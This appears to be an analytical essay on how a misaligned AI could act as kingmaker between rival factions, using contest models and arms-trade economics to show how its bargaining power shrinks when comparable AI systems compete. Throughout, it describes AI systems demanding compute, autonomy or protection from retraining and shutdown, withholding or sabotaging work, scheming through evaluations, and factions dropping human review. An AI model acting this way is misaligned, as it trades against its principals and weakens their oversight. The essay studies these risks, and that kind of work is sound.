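# How rival AI systems on each side erode an AI's kingmaker leverage

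## What gives one AI leverage over two rival factions

A kingmaker is a third party that cannot win a contest itself, or does not try to, but can decide who does. A small political party plays this role when neither large party has a majority, and outside powers have often played it in civil wars. An advanced AI system could hold this position between two human factions, such as states, parties or armies, if they are evenly matched and its help with weapons, intelligence or planning is enough to decide the outcome. If the system is also misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those of the people it works for, it has a reason to bargain with that help. It might ask for computing power, autonomy, or protection from retraining and shutdown in return.

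How much an AI can get from two rival factions depends on what each could do without it. The extreme case, a single AI with no substitute, is a baseline for judging what changes once both sides can use comparable systems.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, described one such bargain in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In his scenario, misaligned AIs have taken control of their own servers while the United States and its allies lead the field. The AIs offer governments that have fallen behind (he mentions North Korea, China and Russia) the technology to catch up. In return they want physical infrastructure, such as server farms that they control and workers to build robots. They warn each government that if it declines, the leaders will pull further ahead or somebody else will take the deal. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman replied that the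 AIs can approach several parties, and that one government's refusal does not stop another from agreeing. He compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where a small force with better weapons recruited local enemies of the Aztecs, who did most of the fighting and were later subjugated by the Spanish too.

A faction can have sensible reasons to risk using an AI it does not trust. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that war leaves less time and fewer resources, which favours fielding a capable system over waiting for a safe one. It also argues that long wars wear down governments until AI fills in for missing officials and officers, and so gains information and autonomy. The paper studies conflicts outside the great powers and calls this the most speculative of the dangers it examines. The untrusted AI's leverage depends heavily on how much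 performance a faction would give up by insisting on a system it can trust. If the loss is very small, neither faction has much reason to use the untrusted AI.

### What the AI might want

An AI's rent, meaning whatever it receives above the minimum it would accept, depends as much on that minimum as on the most a faction would offer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives reasons to think the minimum could be low. A schemer is an AI that hides its misalignment and acts strategically. An early one has perhaps a 1 per cent chance or less of gaining significant control of the future. It expects more capable systems to replace it soon, and it cannot count on them to share its aims. Such an AI might settle for computing time to reflect on its values, a donation to a cause it favours, or copies of itself running in a data centre. The paper considers deals between an AI and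 its own developer, but the AI would have the same weak alternatives when negotiating with two armies.

Whether current models want anything in this sense is unsettled. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a test in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than a simple offer to bring its objection to Fish. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that inner experience doesn't matter as long as the system responds to incentives. The same standard is enough here, because a faction only needs to know what will get it the AI's help.

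### The AI, its copies and its developer

Talk of "the AI" making demands conflates the AI system, its copies and its developer. The system is a trained model whose behaviour comes from a large set of numerical weights. Anyone who holds the weights can run many copies at once, each with its own instructions and conversation. The developer is the company that trained the model and usually controls the machines it runs on.

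The supplier is whoever can grant or withhold the help. If the system does what its developer wants, the supplier is the developer, which will ask for money, long contracts and friendly regulation, as any contractor would. A misaligned AI would seek other terms for itself. Its developer probably plans to replace it within a year, so a promise never to delete its weights has no commercial value, but the AI could value that promise more than any sum of money.

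An AI and its developer can hold power over the same faction at the same time. The developer can cut off access, and the AI can do the work badly even if it has no control over its servers. Redwood Research imagines a system that mostly obeys but sabotages tasks whose results are hard to check. Secret sabotage gives the AI no bargaining power, though, because a faction has no reason to make concessions to stop something it hasn't noticed. To bargain, the AI has to reveal that it is holding back, which is risky when its owners can retrain it.

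A harder problem is whether there are two AIs, or one AI on both sides, when each faction runs the same model on its own machines. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, addresses the equivalent question of whether seventeen instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that rule, two copies with the same aims could plausibly count as one agent, at least until different experiences make them diverge. On one view in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), each running instance is a separate mind. On a competing view, the mind belongs to the model, because the model sustains the character traits that reappear in every instance. A difficulty for the second view is that two instances of one character can hold contradictory beliefs at the same moment.

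The copies' bargaining position depends on whether they choose alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) offers some evidence from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Language models cooperated more when they learned that the other player was similar to them. Their written reasoning suggests a largely selfish motive, because the more similar the other player was, the more they treated its choice as correlated with their own. Some models, however, regarded the other player as wholly separate and betrayed it even at a stated similarity of 100 per cent.

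Two copies on opposite sides of a war might therefore hold out for the same terms without communicating. If they do, the factions effectively face a single supplier, however many copies are running. Agreements between different AIs require other conditions. Copies also complicate the deal for a faction, since a promise from one may not bind the others. Redwood Research suggests including a summary of the deal in later prompts or training the model on documents about it.

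### Leverage and the outside option

*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes how one country can coerce another by threatening to cut off goods that the other needs. The target gives in if losing the goods would be worse than giving in, so the threat is strongest when the goods are important and hard to find elsewhere. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) formalises the argument and defines the limit of this power as the largest private cost that the target will accept to keep the relationship. The cost can be a payment, a trade restriction or a political concession. Giving an AI access to a data centre would also fit the definition.

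A kingmaker's leverage is the most it can demand from a faction, which equals what the faction would lose if the kingmaker refused to help. That loss depends on the faction's outside option, meaning the best it can get if this deal fails. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) also ties bargaining power to the outside option, and adds that the parties can manipulate it. An AI between two factions can worsen a faction's outside option unusually directly, because it can help the faction's enemy as well as withhold its own help.

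### What a sole supplier can charge

In this example, two factions contest a prize worth 100 to each of them. If both or neither have the AI's help, each wins with probability 0.5, so its position is worth 50. If only one has help, it wins with probability 0.9, so its position is worth 90 and its rival's is worth 10. This is a positional contest, meaning that the prize is fixed and one faction's gain is exactly the other's loss. For simplicity, help costs the AI nothing to provide, and each faction cares only about its expected share of the prize minus what it pays.

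Suppose the AI will help only one side and tells faction A that the help will go to B unless A pays. A's position is worth 90 if it gets the help and 10 if B does, so A will pay up to 80. If the AI instead offers to help both factions, each will pay up to 40, because its position is worth 50 when both have help and 10 when only its rival does. The AI can also charge both factions to help neither, on the understanding that if one refuses to pay, the other gets the help. Each faction again compares 50 with 10 and will pay up to 40.

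| Arrangement | A pays | B pays | AI receives | Left to each faction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help A only | 80 | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| Help both | 40 | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| Help neither | 40 | 40 | 80 | 10 |

The AI's total never changes because the factions' positions always add up to 100, whoever has help, and the AI can leave either faction with as little as 10 by helping its rival. Since that is the worst the AI can do, neither faction will accept a deal that leaves it with less than 10. The factions therefore keep 20 between them, and the AI takes the other 80. More generally, if the prize is worth V and a faction that alone has help wins with probability p, the AI collects (2p − 1)V. This is zero if help makes no difference and the whole prize if help guarantees victory.

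Each faction would have had 50 without the AI and has only 10 with it. The AI's help gains them nothing overall, because the prize is no bigger than before. If the AI offered to help both or neither, it could collect nothing by threatening to walk away, because each faction would then go back to 50. All of its income from those two arrangements comes from each side's fear that it might help the other.

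Even if the factions understand all this, they may be unable to escape it, because the AI can set terms that put them in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose it asks each faction for 39 in return for helping both. If B accepts, A has 11 by accepting and 10 by refusing. If B refuses, A has 51 by accepting and 50 by refusing. Accepting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both accept and end up with 11 each, though they would have had 50 each if both had refused.

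In a purely positional contest, the three arrangements earn the AI the same amount before costs, so it profits most from helping neither side if help costs anything to provide. At a cost of 5 for each side it helps, the AI clears 70 from helping both, 75 from helping one and 80 from helping neither.

### The arms dealer who sells to both sides

The economics of the arms trade supports this arithmetic and shows where it fails. *War profiteering* (Vesperoni, 2014) models a dealer who cares only about profit and faces two buyers fighting over resources. The dealer makes each buyer a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a quantity of weapons at a set price. A contest success function then converts the two stocks of weapons into shares of the resources. Vesperoni calls the function exhaustive if the buyers' shares always add up to the whole prize. He proves that under an exhaustive function, the dealer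 never does best by arming only one side, and instead sells to both if the weapons are cheap enough to supply or to neither if they are not.

In the running example, if the dealer makes an acceptable offer to A alone, A's refusal leaves both sides unarmed, so A compares 90 with 50 and pays 40. If the dealer sells to both, each buyer compares 50 with 10 and also pays 40, so the second sale brings in as much as the first. The same holds for other numbers, as long as the shares add up to one. If a buyer who alone has weapons gets a share s, an unarmed buyer facing an armed rival gets 1 − s, and will pay 1/2 − (1 − s) = s − 1/2 to draw level. A lone buyer pays the same amount to get ahead.

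The lone buyer pays only 40 here, instead of the exclusive price of 80 in the table, because this dealer cannot threaten to send the weapons to B if A refuses. The price for helping both does not depend on that threat, since each buyer already expects the other to accept.

Vesperoni also gives examples in which the dealer does better to arm one side. They all involve a third party with a claim on the prize:

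- An unarmed buyer gets nothing in any case, and the slightest advantage in weapons is decisive. The dealer can take the whole prize from one buyer. Selling to both would bring in the same money at twice the cost.
- The third party has a fixed stock of weapons, and the buyers' shares rise more gradually with their own. The dealer arms one buyer if extra weapons bring increasing returns, and both if the returns diminish.
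- The two buyers' joint share shrinks as they arm against each other. With cheap weapons the dealer supplies one buyer and gets a better price by keeping the other unarmed.

So the table is most reliable when two factions are the only serious claimants and their struggle leaves the prize intact. An election or an arms race comes close to meeting both conditions. A shooting war may not, and Vesperoni doubts that exhaustive functions suit violent conflicts, because fighting can destroy the prize.

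He also lists sellers who supplied both sides. The gunmakers of Liège armed the Dutch rebels and their Spanish enemies, and in the 1880s the Swedish firm Nordenfelt sold early submarines to both Greece and the Ottoman Empire. He takes such cases as signs of a profit motive, reasoning that a seller with political aims would arm only its favourite. But his list also includes the United States, which had a political aim when it sold comparable amounts of weapons to Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Israel to maintain a balance of power. An AI that helps both factions might likewise want the most it can get in return, or it might prefer a stalemate for reasons of its own.

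### Charging for restraint

Vesperoni's dealer earns money only on weapons it delivers. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models a seller of one indivisible object who can also collect from buyers who receive nothing. Each potential buyer values owning the object and suffers a loss if someone else gets it, and the size of the loss depends on who that is. Before any sale, the seller announces who will get the object and who will pay, depending on which buyers take part. If one buyer stays away, the object goes to whichever participant would hurt the absentee most. Under that rule, every buyer does best to take part, whatever the others do, and will pay to avoid the outcome it fears most.

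The seller's greatest possible revenue is then the sum of the buyers' worst fears plus any net gain from a sale. That gain is the new owner's value minus the harm to everyone else, or zero if the harm is greater. In the running example, each side starts at 50, and help for one side alone is worth 40 to that side and harms its rival by 40. The fears add up to 80 and a sale adds nothing, which is why helping one side and helping neither brought in the same amount.

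If an AI-assisted victory also destroyed 5 of the 10 left to the loser, the tie would break in favor of restraint, because the exclusive price would rise to 85 and the payment for restraint to 90. Jehiel and colleagues show that when a sale would do more harm than it is worth to any buyer, the seller does best to keep the object and charge everyone for doing so.

Jehiel and colleagues use Ukraine as their example. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited a large nuclear arsenal that included 176 intercontinental missiles. Neither the United States nor Russia had any use for the weapons, but both feared that Ukraine might sell them or lose track of them. Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and began to dismantle the arsenal. The United States first pledged $175 million. In 1994 it gave $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million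 for dismantling, and President Clinton added $200 million. Jehiel and colleagues put the debts that Russia cancelled at around $900 million.

The parallel is loose because Washington and Moscow wanted the same outcome and were not bidding against each other for the missiles. Ukraine also had good reason to disarm without being paid, since maintaining the arsenal would have cost an estimated $5 billion a year. Jehiel and colleagues claim only to add an economic element to the story. Still, two governments paid a third a great deal to keep its weapons out of other buyers' hands, and an AI could similarly demand payment for staying neutral.

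### What the benchmark takes for granted

Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit itself to its rules, including threats it might later prefer not to carry out. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1995) drop that assumption in *Negative Externalities May Cause Delay in Negotiation*. In each round, their seller makes an offer to one randomly chosen buyer, and the game ends with a sale or at a deadline. With three buyers, there can be a long stalemate because two buyers who both fear the third each wait for the other to buy.

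An AI selling its help does surprisingly well with only two factions, A and B. In the last round, A pays 40 because refusing would leave neither side with help. One round earlier, if A refuses, the AI is equally likely to meet B next, which would leave A with 10, or A again, which would leave A with 50. A therefore expects 30 from refusing, so it pays 60 now for help that brings it 90. The price is 70 one round before that, then 75, and it approaches 80 as the game gets longer. An AI with plenty of time and access to the rival may therefore not need a binding threat.

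To charge one faction 80 for exclusive help, the AI must be able to commit to not helping the other. Ukraine could have sold a given missile only once, but an AI can sell the same help again. After taking 80 from A, it could go to B, who would pay up to 40 to get from 10 back to 50. A faction that foresees this will pay only 40, as though the AI were openly helping both sides, and the AI's total is still 80. In this example, commitment affects who pays much more than how much the AI collects.

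The calculations also assume a single supplier. If a faction can turn to another AI, its outside option is worth more than 10, so the figures are lower.

The last assumption is that the factions have no pact. If both refuse to deal, each keeps 50 and the AI gets nothing. Jehiel and colleagues find that an agreement only to refuse does not hold, because once one side has refused, the AI can tempt the other by offering to help it alone for a little under 40. If the buyers can pay each other, a pact can usually leave its members better off than the seller's scheme does, but a seller who anticipates a particular pact can design an offer that lures some member away.

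A faction may not give the AI the reward it promised. Vesperoni points out that a buyer with new weapons is well placed to refuse to pay for them, though he leaves this problem out of his model. Redwood Research regards making credible promises as the main obstacle to any deal with an AI, mostly because the AI has little reason to believe that humans will keep theirs. An AI that waits for its reward until the war is over has already given the help that made it worth rewarding, so it would do better to ask for servers and computing time in advance.

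## Interchangeable AI suppliers and the fall in what each can demand

A sole supplier can collect 80 from the two factions because neither has anyone else to turn to. Suppose instead that two AI systems, X and Y, could each provide the help. The argument that their rivalry removes the leverage has four premises:

- X and Y are equally capable. Help from either has the same effect on the contest, and help from both adds nothing to help from one.
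- Each is able and willing to help either faction, or both at once.
- A faction can switch from one to the other quickly and at no cost.
- X and Y do not coordinate their demands.

None of these four conditions is safe to assume. For example, a supplier with a small lead in capability can use it to demand more, and a faction that needs months to change supplier has to accept many demands from its current one. The case in which all four hold is still useful, because it sets an upper limit on how much competition could reduce what a supplier can demand.

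### How undercutting removes the rent

Economists call this kind of rivalry Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883. In the running example, suppose X first asks each faction for 40, the most a sole supplier could demand from each for helping both. If Y asks for 39, both factions choose Y, which collects 78 while X collects nothing. X can win them back by asking for 38, and Y can reply with 37.

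Matching prices don't last either. If X and Y both ask for 20 and take one faction each, each earns 20, but either could ask for 19, serve both factions and earn 38. At any price above zero, at least one supplier gains by lowering its price. The undercutting stops at zero because help costs nothing to provide in this example. The suppliers' rent has fallen from 80 to zero, and each faction's position is worth 50 again, as it was before there was any AI.

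The definition of leverage gives the same result. If X refused, A would now lose only what Y demands in X's place. If Y demands 12, X can demand up to 12, and X's demands limit Y's in the same way.

Competition also makes useless the threats that a sole supplier could make. If X threatens to help B, A loses nothing, since B could already get help from Y and so can A. X can't sell its neutrality either, because A would have no use for X's promise to stay out of the contest while Y remains free to help B.

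If help costs 5 for each side, the price stops falling at 5 and each faction keeps 45. The factions are still in a prisoner's dilemma, but they lose much less from it.

### Buying up both suppliers

Faction A might try to escape this stalemate by paying both suppliers, X and Y, to refuse B. If that worked, A's position would rise from 50 to 90 and B's would fall to 10. But B needs only one supplier, and it would pay either of them up to 40 to avoid the loss. A would therefore have to pay each supplier at least 40, spending at least 80 in total to gain 40.

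The plan still fails if A approaches the suppliers one at a time. Suppose X expects to earn nothing from price competition and sells A an exclusive deal for 1. Y is now the only supplier B can use and could charge B 40, so it will demand at least 40 from A to turn B away. A would spend at least 41 to gain 40. The attempt could still do B a lot of harm, because without competition from X, Y can charge B the full 40. B therefore has good reason to keep X available by making it a better offer early on.

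A's attempt to buy out every supplier fails because whatever A gains by shutting B out, B loses. B will therefore pay up to that amount to keep even one supplier, and A has to match that offer for each of them. With two suppliers, A has to spend twice its gain, and with five, five times its gain, whatever the size of the prize.

If the contest is not positional, a buy-out can be worthwhile. For example, a war in which both factions have AI help might be so destructive that each faction's position is worth only 20, while a faction that alone has help still gets 90 and leaves its rival 10. Shutting B out is then worth 70 to A, and B would pay only 10 to stop it. A could pay each of the two suppliers 10 and come out 50 ahead. But B could also bid for both suppliers. Since each faction would much rather have 90 than 10, the bidding could climb to about 80, the same amount a sole supplier would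 have collected. A buy-out is therefore more likely to be worthwhile in a shooting war than in an election or an arms race.

### When computing power is scarce

Bertrand's argument assumes that either seller could serve the whole market. In 1897 the Irish economist Francis Edgeworth pointed out that sellers with limited capacity may behave quite differently. This could apply to AI suppliers, because AI systems need a great deal of computing power to run.

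Suppose X and Y each have enough capacity to help only one faction. If both ask for 40, X helps A and Y helps B. Neither supplier has a reason to lower its price, because it is already using all its capacity. A can't refuse X's price, because Y has no capacity left and A would have only 10 without help. The suppliers earn 80 in total without colluding. A third supplier of the same size would have no customer at these prices, so it would undercut the others and the price would start to fall.

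If X can serve both factions and Y only one, no price is stable. X can undercut Y and serve both, or it can leave one faction to Y and charge 40 to the other. Undercutting brings in more as long as the price is above 20. Below 20, X earns more by returning to 40, Y then raises its own price to just under 40, and the cycle begins again.

A faction therefore needs both a second supplier and spare capacity in the market. It can provide some of that capacity itself if it owns a data centre and can download a capable model to run there.

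### Payment in autonomy or access

If the AIs want something other than money, Y can still undercut X when the demand can be reduced, for example by asking for fewer servers or narrower permissions. A promise never to delete an AI's weights is harder to reduce, but a rival could win the work by not asking for one.

The two AIs may also have different minimums. Suppose X would help A in return for computing time, at a loss to A of 5, while Y insists on a degree of autonomy, at a loss to A of 30. A prefers X, but X can ask for anything up to 30, because that is what A would have to give Y. Competition has reduced X's leverage over A only from 40 to 30. Two equally undemanding suppliers would protect A much more. Redwood Research's argument that an early schemer might accept little is therefore reassuring here only if it applies to at least two of the AIs on offer.

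A more serious difficulty is that the job itself gives a misaligned AI some of what it wants. The AI can't plan a faction's supply lines without seeing the faction's data, or direct its drones without some authority over them. A has to give this access to whichever AI it hires, so neither AI can win the job by offering to do without it. An AI that values the access enough would ask for nothing else, and might even offer extra help to get the position. A would then be giving the AI something of great value to it, even though the AI had made no demands.

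### Competing on trust and on speed

When X and Y demand the same, a faction will choose between them on other grounds, such as which it trusts more. This could help the factions, because each supplier has a reason to expose the other's faults. X gains, for example, if it can show A that Y has sabotaged its work. But a misaligned AI has just as much reason as an aligned one to look trustworthy, and if A can't tell them apart, it will reward whichever is more convincing.

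Suppliers could also compete by offering faster help with less human review. Suppose that skipping review raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 as long as B keeps its own checks. A gains 10 and B loses 10, so B has the same reason to drop its checks. Once both skip review, each is back at 50, with less oversight of an AI it doesn't trust. War probably makes this worse because, as Kempkey and colleagues argue, it leaves less time to wait for a safe system. What suppliers demand can fall even as this happens, since the lost oversight isn't counted in their demands.

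### Competition between misaligned advisers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that rivalry can make misaligned AIs useful. In their model, a user must choose an action without knowing a fact about the world that determines which action is best. Several AIs know more than the user, but each has its own preferences about what the user should do. Each AI first commits to a rule for how it will respond in any conversation, much as a developer does when it releases a model with fixed weights. The user sees the rules, talks to the AIs and then acts. Collina and colleagues ask how well the user does in a Nash equilibrium, where no AI could get an outcome it prefers by changing only its own rule.

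The main condition is that the user's preferences lie roughly within the range spanned by the AIs' preferences. Write u for the user's utility, which depends on the action and the state of the world, and U₁ to Uₖ for the utilities of the k AIs. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c

differs from u by at most ε for every action and every state of the world. No single AI has to be close to the user. The example in the paper is a doctor who consults AIs built by rival drug companies. Each AI prefers better treatment, other things being equal, but also favours its own company's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, the favouritism cancels out in the average.

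The proof is easiest to follow when the user evaluates all the AIs and then picks the best one. Any AI could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use, and if the user is currently doing worse than that rule would allow, the user would choose the AI that switched. In equilibrium, no AI prefers the outcome of switching, so the weighted average of the AIs' utilities would be no higher after a switch than it is now. That average tracks the user's utility to within ε, so the user gets at most 2ε less than a perfectly aligned AI would provide.

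This version needs no further assumptions. For a user who consults all the AIs at once, the theorem also requires that a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best action. A third theorem relaxes that requirement for a user who reports beliefs honestly and is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. It assumes that the user's information and the AIs' information overlap, so that each is worth less to someone who already has the other.

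Collina and colleagues also show that opposed advisers are not enough if they ignore one another. In their example, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The two lawyers' preferences add up exactly to the judge's. But if each lawyer acts as though the judge had no other adviser, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer passes off half of the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge then averages 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies the related case of a single misaligned adviser, where the user gets only what the adviser's own best policy happens to leave.

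The experiments mostly test whether the condition on preferences is realistic. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, scored 1,000 moral scenarios using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rephrasings of it to represent misaligned AIs. The best weighted combination of the 100 sets of scores had about 52 per cent less squared error, measured against the user's scores, than the best single set. For film ratings, where the target was real viewers' average scores, the reduction was more than 70 per cent. In a separate simulation of the selection game with up to six AIs, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guaranteed, and in most cases adding a second AI improved the user's result a lot.

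Rephrasings of one prompt are likely to scatter around the target, so it isn't surprising that their errors partly cancel. The result also held when Collina and colleagues used more varied personas, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst. Neither test covers a preference that all the AIs share. If every AI favors more computing power or less oversight, every weighted average of their preferences has the same bias. The gap ε is then large, so the guarantee is weak. This shared preference is the main danger for a faction worried about a kingmaker, and competition between advisers does not cancel it.

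The model also has only one user, and therefore no enemy. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many users, but each user's payoff still depends only on that user's own action. Good advice to one user therefore never hurts another, whereas in a positional contest it would. Competition works well in the extended model if the AIs can treat each user differently, but it can fail completely if each AI has to behave the same way towards everyone. In one example with two users and two AIs, each AI cares more about keeping one particular user ignorant than about informing the other. In one equilibrium both AIs reveal nothing, and neither can gain by speaking up alone. Two AIs that favour opposite sides in a war might do the same if both sides could read everything they said.

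The theorems also make two assumptions that matter to factions that don't trust their AIs. They assume that the user knows how each AI will behave before relying on it, which excludes a scheming AI that behaves well during evaluation and changes afterwards. They also assume a Nash equilibrium, in which no AI can gain by changing its behaviour alone, but this doesn't rule out several AIs gaining by agreeing to change together.

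### Prices and switching in the commercial market

The market for language models suggests how realistic the premises of price competition are. It has many sellers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to models from many companies. The number of models on it rose from 253 to 651 during 2025, and the number of companies running models for customers rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 a year later. Performance that was state of the art in 2023 had become about a thousand times cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. A standard index of market concentration, which is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years.

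Little of this looks like Bertrand's undercutting. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, find that the price of a given level of quality falls by about 71 per cent a year, almost entirely because new models offer more for the money. Sellers change the list price of an existing model in only 3.5 per cent of weeks, and they raise the prices of heavily used models as often as they cut them. At the top of the market, Du finds almost no trend in prices, because models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as models that don't. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models have kept buyers' costs from falling, even though the price per token (the unit of text sellers charge for) has dropped.

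The closest thing to identical sellers is companies hosting the same open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Demirer and colleagues count 14 such models with at least ten hosts each, and their prices change much more often than those of closed models. The estimates suggest that a host that cuts its price by 10 per cent gains only a little over 10 per cent more use, whereas in Bertrand's model even a slight cut would win it every customer. This is perhaps because hosts also differ in speed and reliability. Open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet they account for under 30 per cent of use. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that demand for open models is also concentrated, with five model families taking 87 per cent of the requests in its sample. *State of AI* (2026) finds only a weak link between price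 and use across models, and concludes that closed providers keep their pricing power where the stakes are high, as they would be for a faction at war.

The evidence on switching is mixed. Demirer and colleagues report that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms sent over 90 per cent of their work to a single model. On OpenRouter, where buyers can switch models by editing one line of code, Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks, and that newer models from rival developers take about four fifths of what it loses over its first year. However, *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a workshop summary from MIT FutureTech, reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from other developers' users.

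Both findings can be true if rivals win mostly new business. In a typical leading model's first year, OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold, and among models still on sale at the end of that year, the median model's own revenue fell by only 8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the buyers they studied can switch unusually freely, and that large companies with thoroughly tested systems probably switch more slowly. An army that had built its planning around one AI would presumably be slower still.

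These figures make it plausible that two factions could each find several capable suppliers. They are much weaker evidence about what a misaligned AI would demand, because developers set the prices to earn revenue. Commercial customers also seldom face a rival whose purchase of the same model could ruin them. A faction might pay its supplier a few dollars per million tokens and still find that the AI holds back its best work until it gets more autonomy. Competition between developers would lower the token price, but to reduce the AI's demand for autonomy, the faction would need another AI that could do the work and would ask for less.

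## How a small capability edge can preserve leverage

Undercutting between AI systems removes their leverage only if a faction does not care which system it hires. If system X is slightly better than system Y, a faction that picks Y because it asks for less may end up facing a rival that picked X. X can therefore demand something for its advantage even if Y asks for nothing. How much it can demand depends on how far a small difference in strength changes the chance of winning.

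### The contest formula

In the standard formula, a side's chance of winning is its strength raised to a power r, divided by the sum of both sides' strengths raised to r. If A has strength a and B has strength b, A wins with probability

p = aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ).

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, credits the formula to the economist Gordon Tullock and applies it to wars, elections, strikes and lawsuits. The exponent r measures how decisive small advantages are. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, explain r in terms of noise. When r is near zero, the outcome is almost a lottery, and as r grows, the stronger side becomes more certain to win. Hirshleifer points out that Frederick Lanchester's equations of military combat are the extreme case, because in them the side with more fighting power always wins.

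Suppose X gives a faction 10 per cent more strength than Y does, the factions are otherwise equal, and either can have Y at cost, which is zero here. A faction with X then has a strength of 1.1, compared with 1 for a faction with Y. If r is 5, the faction with X wins with probability 1.1⁵ / (1.1⁵ + 1), or about 0.617.

X can now bargain as a sole supplier would. If X threatens to help B unless A pays, A's position is worth 61.7 with X's help and 38.3 if X helps B, so A will pay up to 23.4. If X offers to help both, each faction's position is worth 50 if it accepts and 38.3 if only its rival has X's help, so each will pay up to 11.7, for the same total of 23.4. The total is still (2p − 1)V, but p is now the chance of winning with the best AI against the second best.

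| r | 1.1ʳ | Chance of winning with X against Y | X can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.524 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.617 | 23.4 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.722 | 44.3 |
| Any advantage wins | no limit | 1 | almost 100 |

Y gets nothing in any of these cases. Competition from Y protects the factions well when r is 1, but hardly at all when any advantage, however small, is enough to win.

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two strengths, so a 10 per cent edge is worth the same in a skirmish as in a world war. Hirshleifer proposes an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the strengths. At one of the settings he plots, a side with strength 110 against 100 has a 0.60 probability of winning, and X could collect about 20. If both sides double, to 220 against 200, the probability rises to 0.69 and X could collect about 38. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio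 version suits idealised battles with full information, and the difference version suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Most real wars seem closer to the second kind, so the same percentage lead may give an AI more leverage as a war grows.

### Comparison with superstars

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in talent can produce very large differences in income. Lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, since several mediocre concerts don't add up to one outstanding one. Recordings and broadcasts also let one performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost. In one of Rosen's examples, a surgeon saves 10 per cent more lives than other surgeons, and most patients would pay a premium of more than 10 per cent for that surgeon's services.

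An AI developer can likewise serve many customers with one set of weights if it has the computing power. A weaker AI is less certain to be a poor substitute, because a faction with spare computing power can run more copies of it or let it reason for longer. Rosen's stars grow rich by attracting a large share of a big market, whereas X has only two customers and earns what each would pay to keep X from giving its rival an edge. A better singer also gives the audience a better concert, but if both factions hire X, each has the same chance of winning as if both had hired Y.

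### Luck and human strength

The large sums in the table depend on the factions being almost equal without AI. Suppose instead that A is 1.5 times as strong as B. If r is 5, the most X can collect in total falls from 23 to 10. If r is 10, it falls from 44 to less than 4. If the stronger side always wins, X can collect nothing, because A will win whichever AI either side has. A more decisive contest therefore helps the best AI only if its edge is large enough to change which faction is ahead.

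Computing power alone could cause such an imbalance, because a country with more of it could get much more help from an equally good model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China.

Evidence from battles gives some support to the idea that small advantages matter most when the sides are nearly equal. Hirshleifer cites Trevor Dupuy's study of fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which found that the returns to extra forces were greatest near equality. The returns peaked slightly away from exact equality, which Dupuy attributed to the German army's more effective units. That human difference would count in the contest formula just as a better AI would.

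Stalemates also reduce the value of an edge. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the formula that allows for draws. Suppose r is 5, a draw splits the prize evenly, and half of all contests would end in a draw if both factions used Y. X could then collect about 13, compared with 23 without draws.

A 10 per cent difference in a faction's total strength may also require a large gap between two AIs. In the running example, help for one side alone changes the odds from even to nine to one, which takes a 25 per cent increase in strength if r is 10. A second-best AI that left its faction 10 per cent weaker than the best one would add only about 13 per cent, roughly half as much. Where humans and ordinary weapons still provide most of a faction's strength, two nearly equal AIs will produce a much smaller edge than the one in the table.

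### An edge in one field

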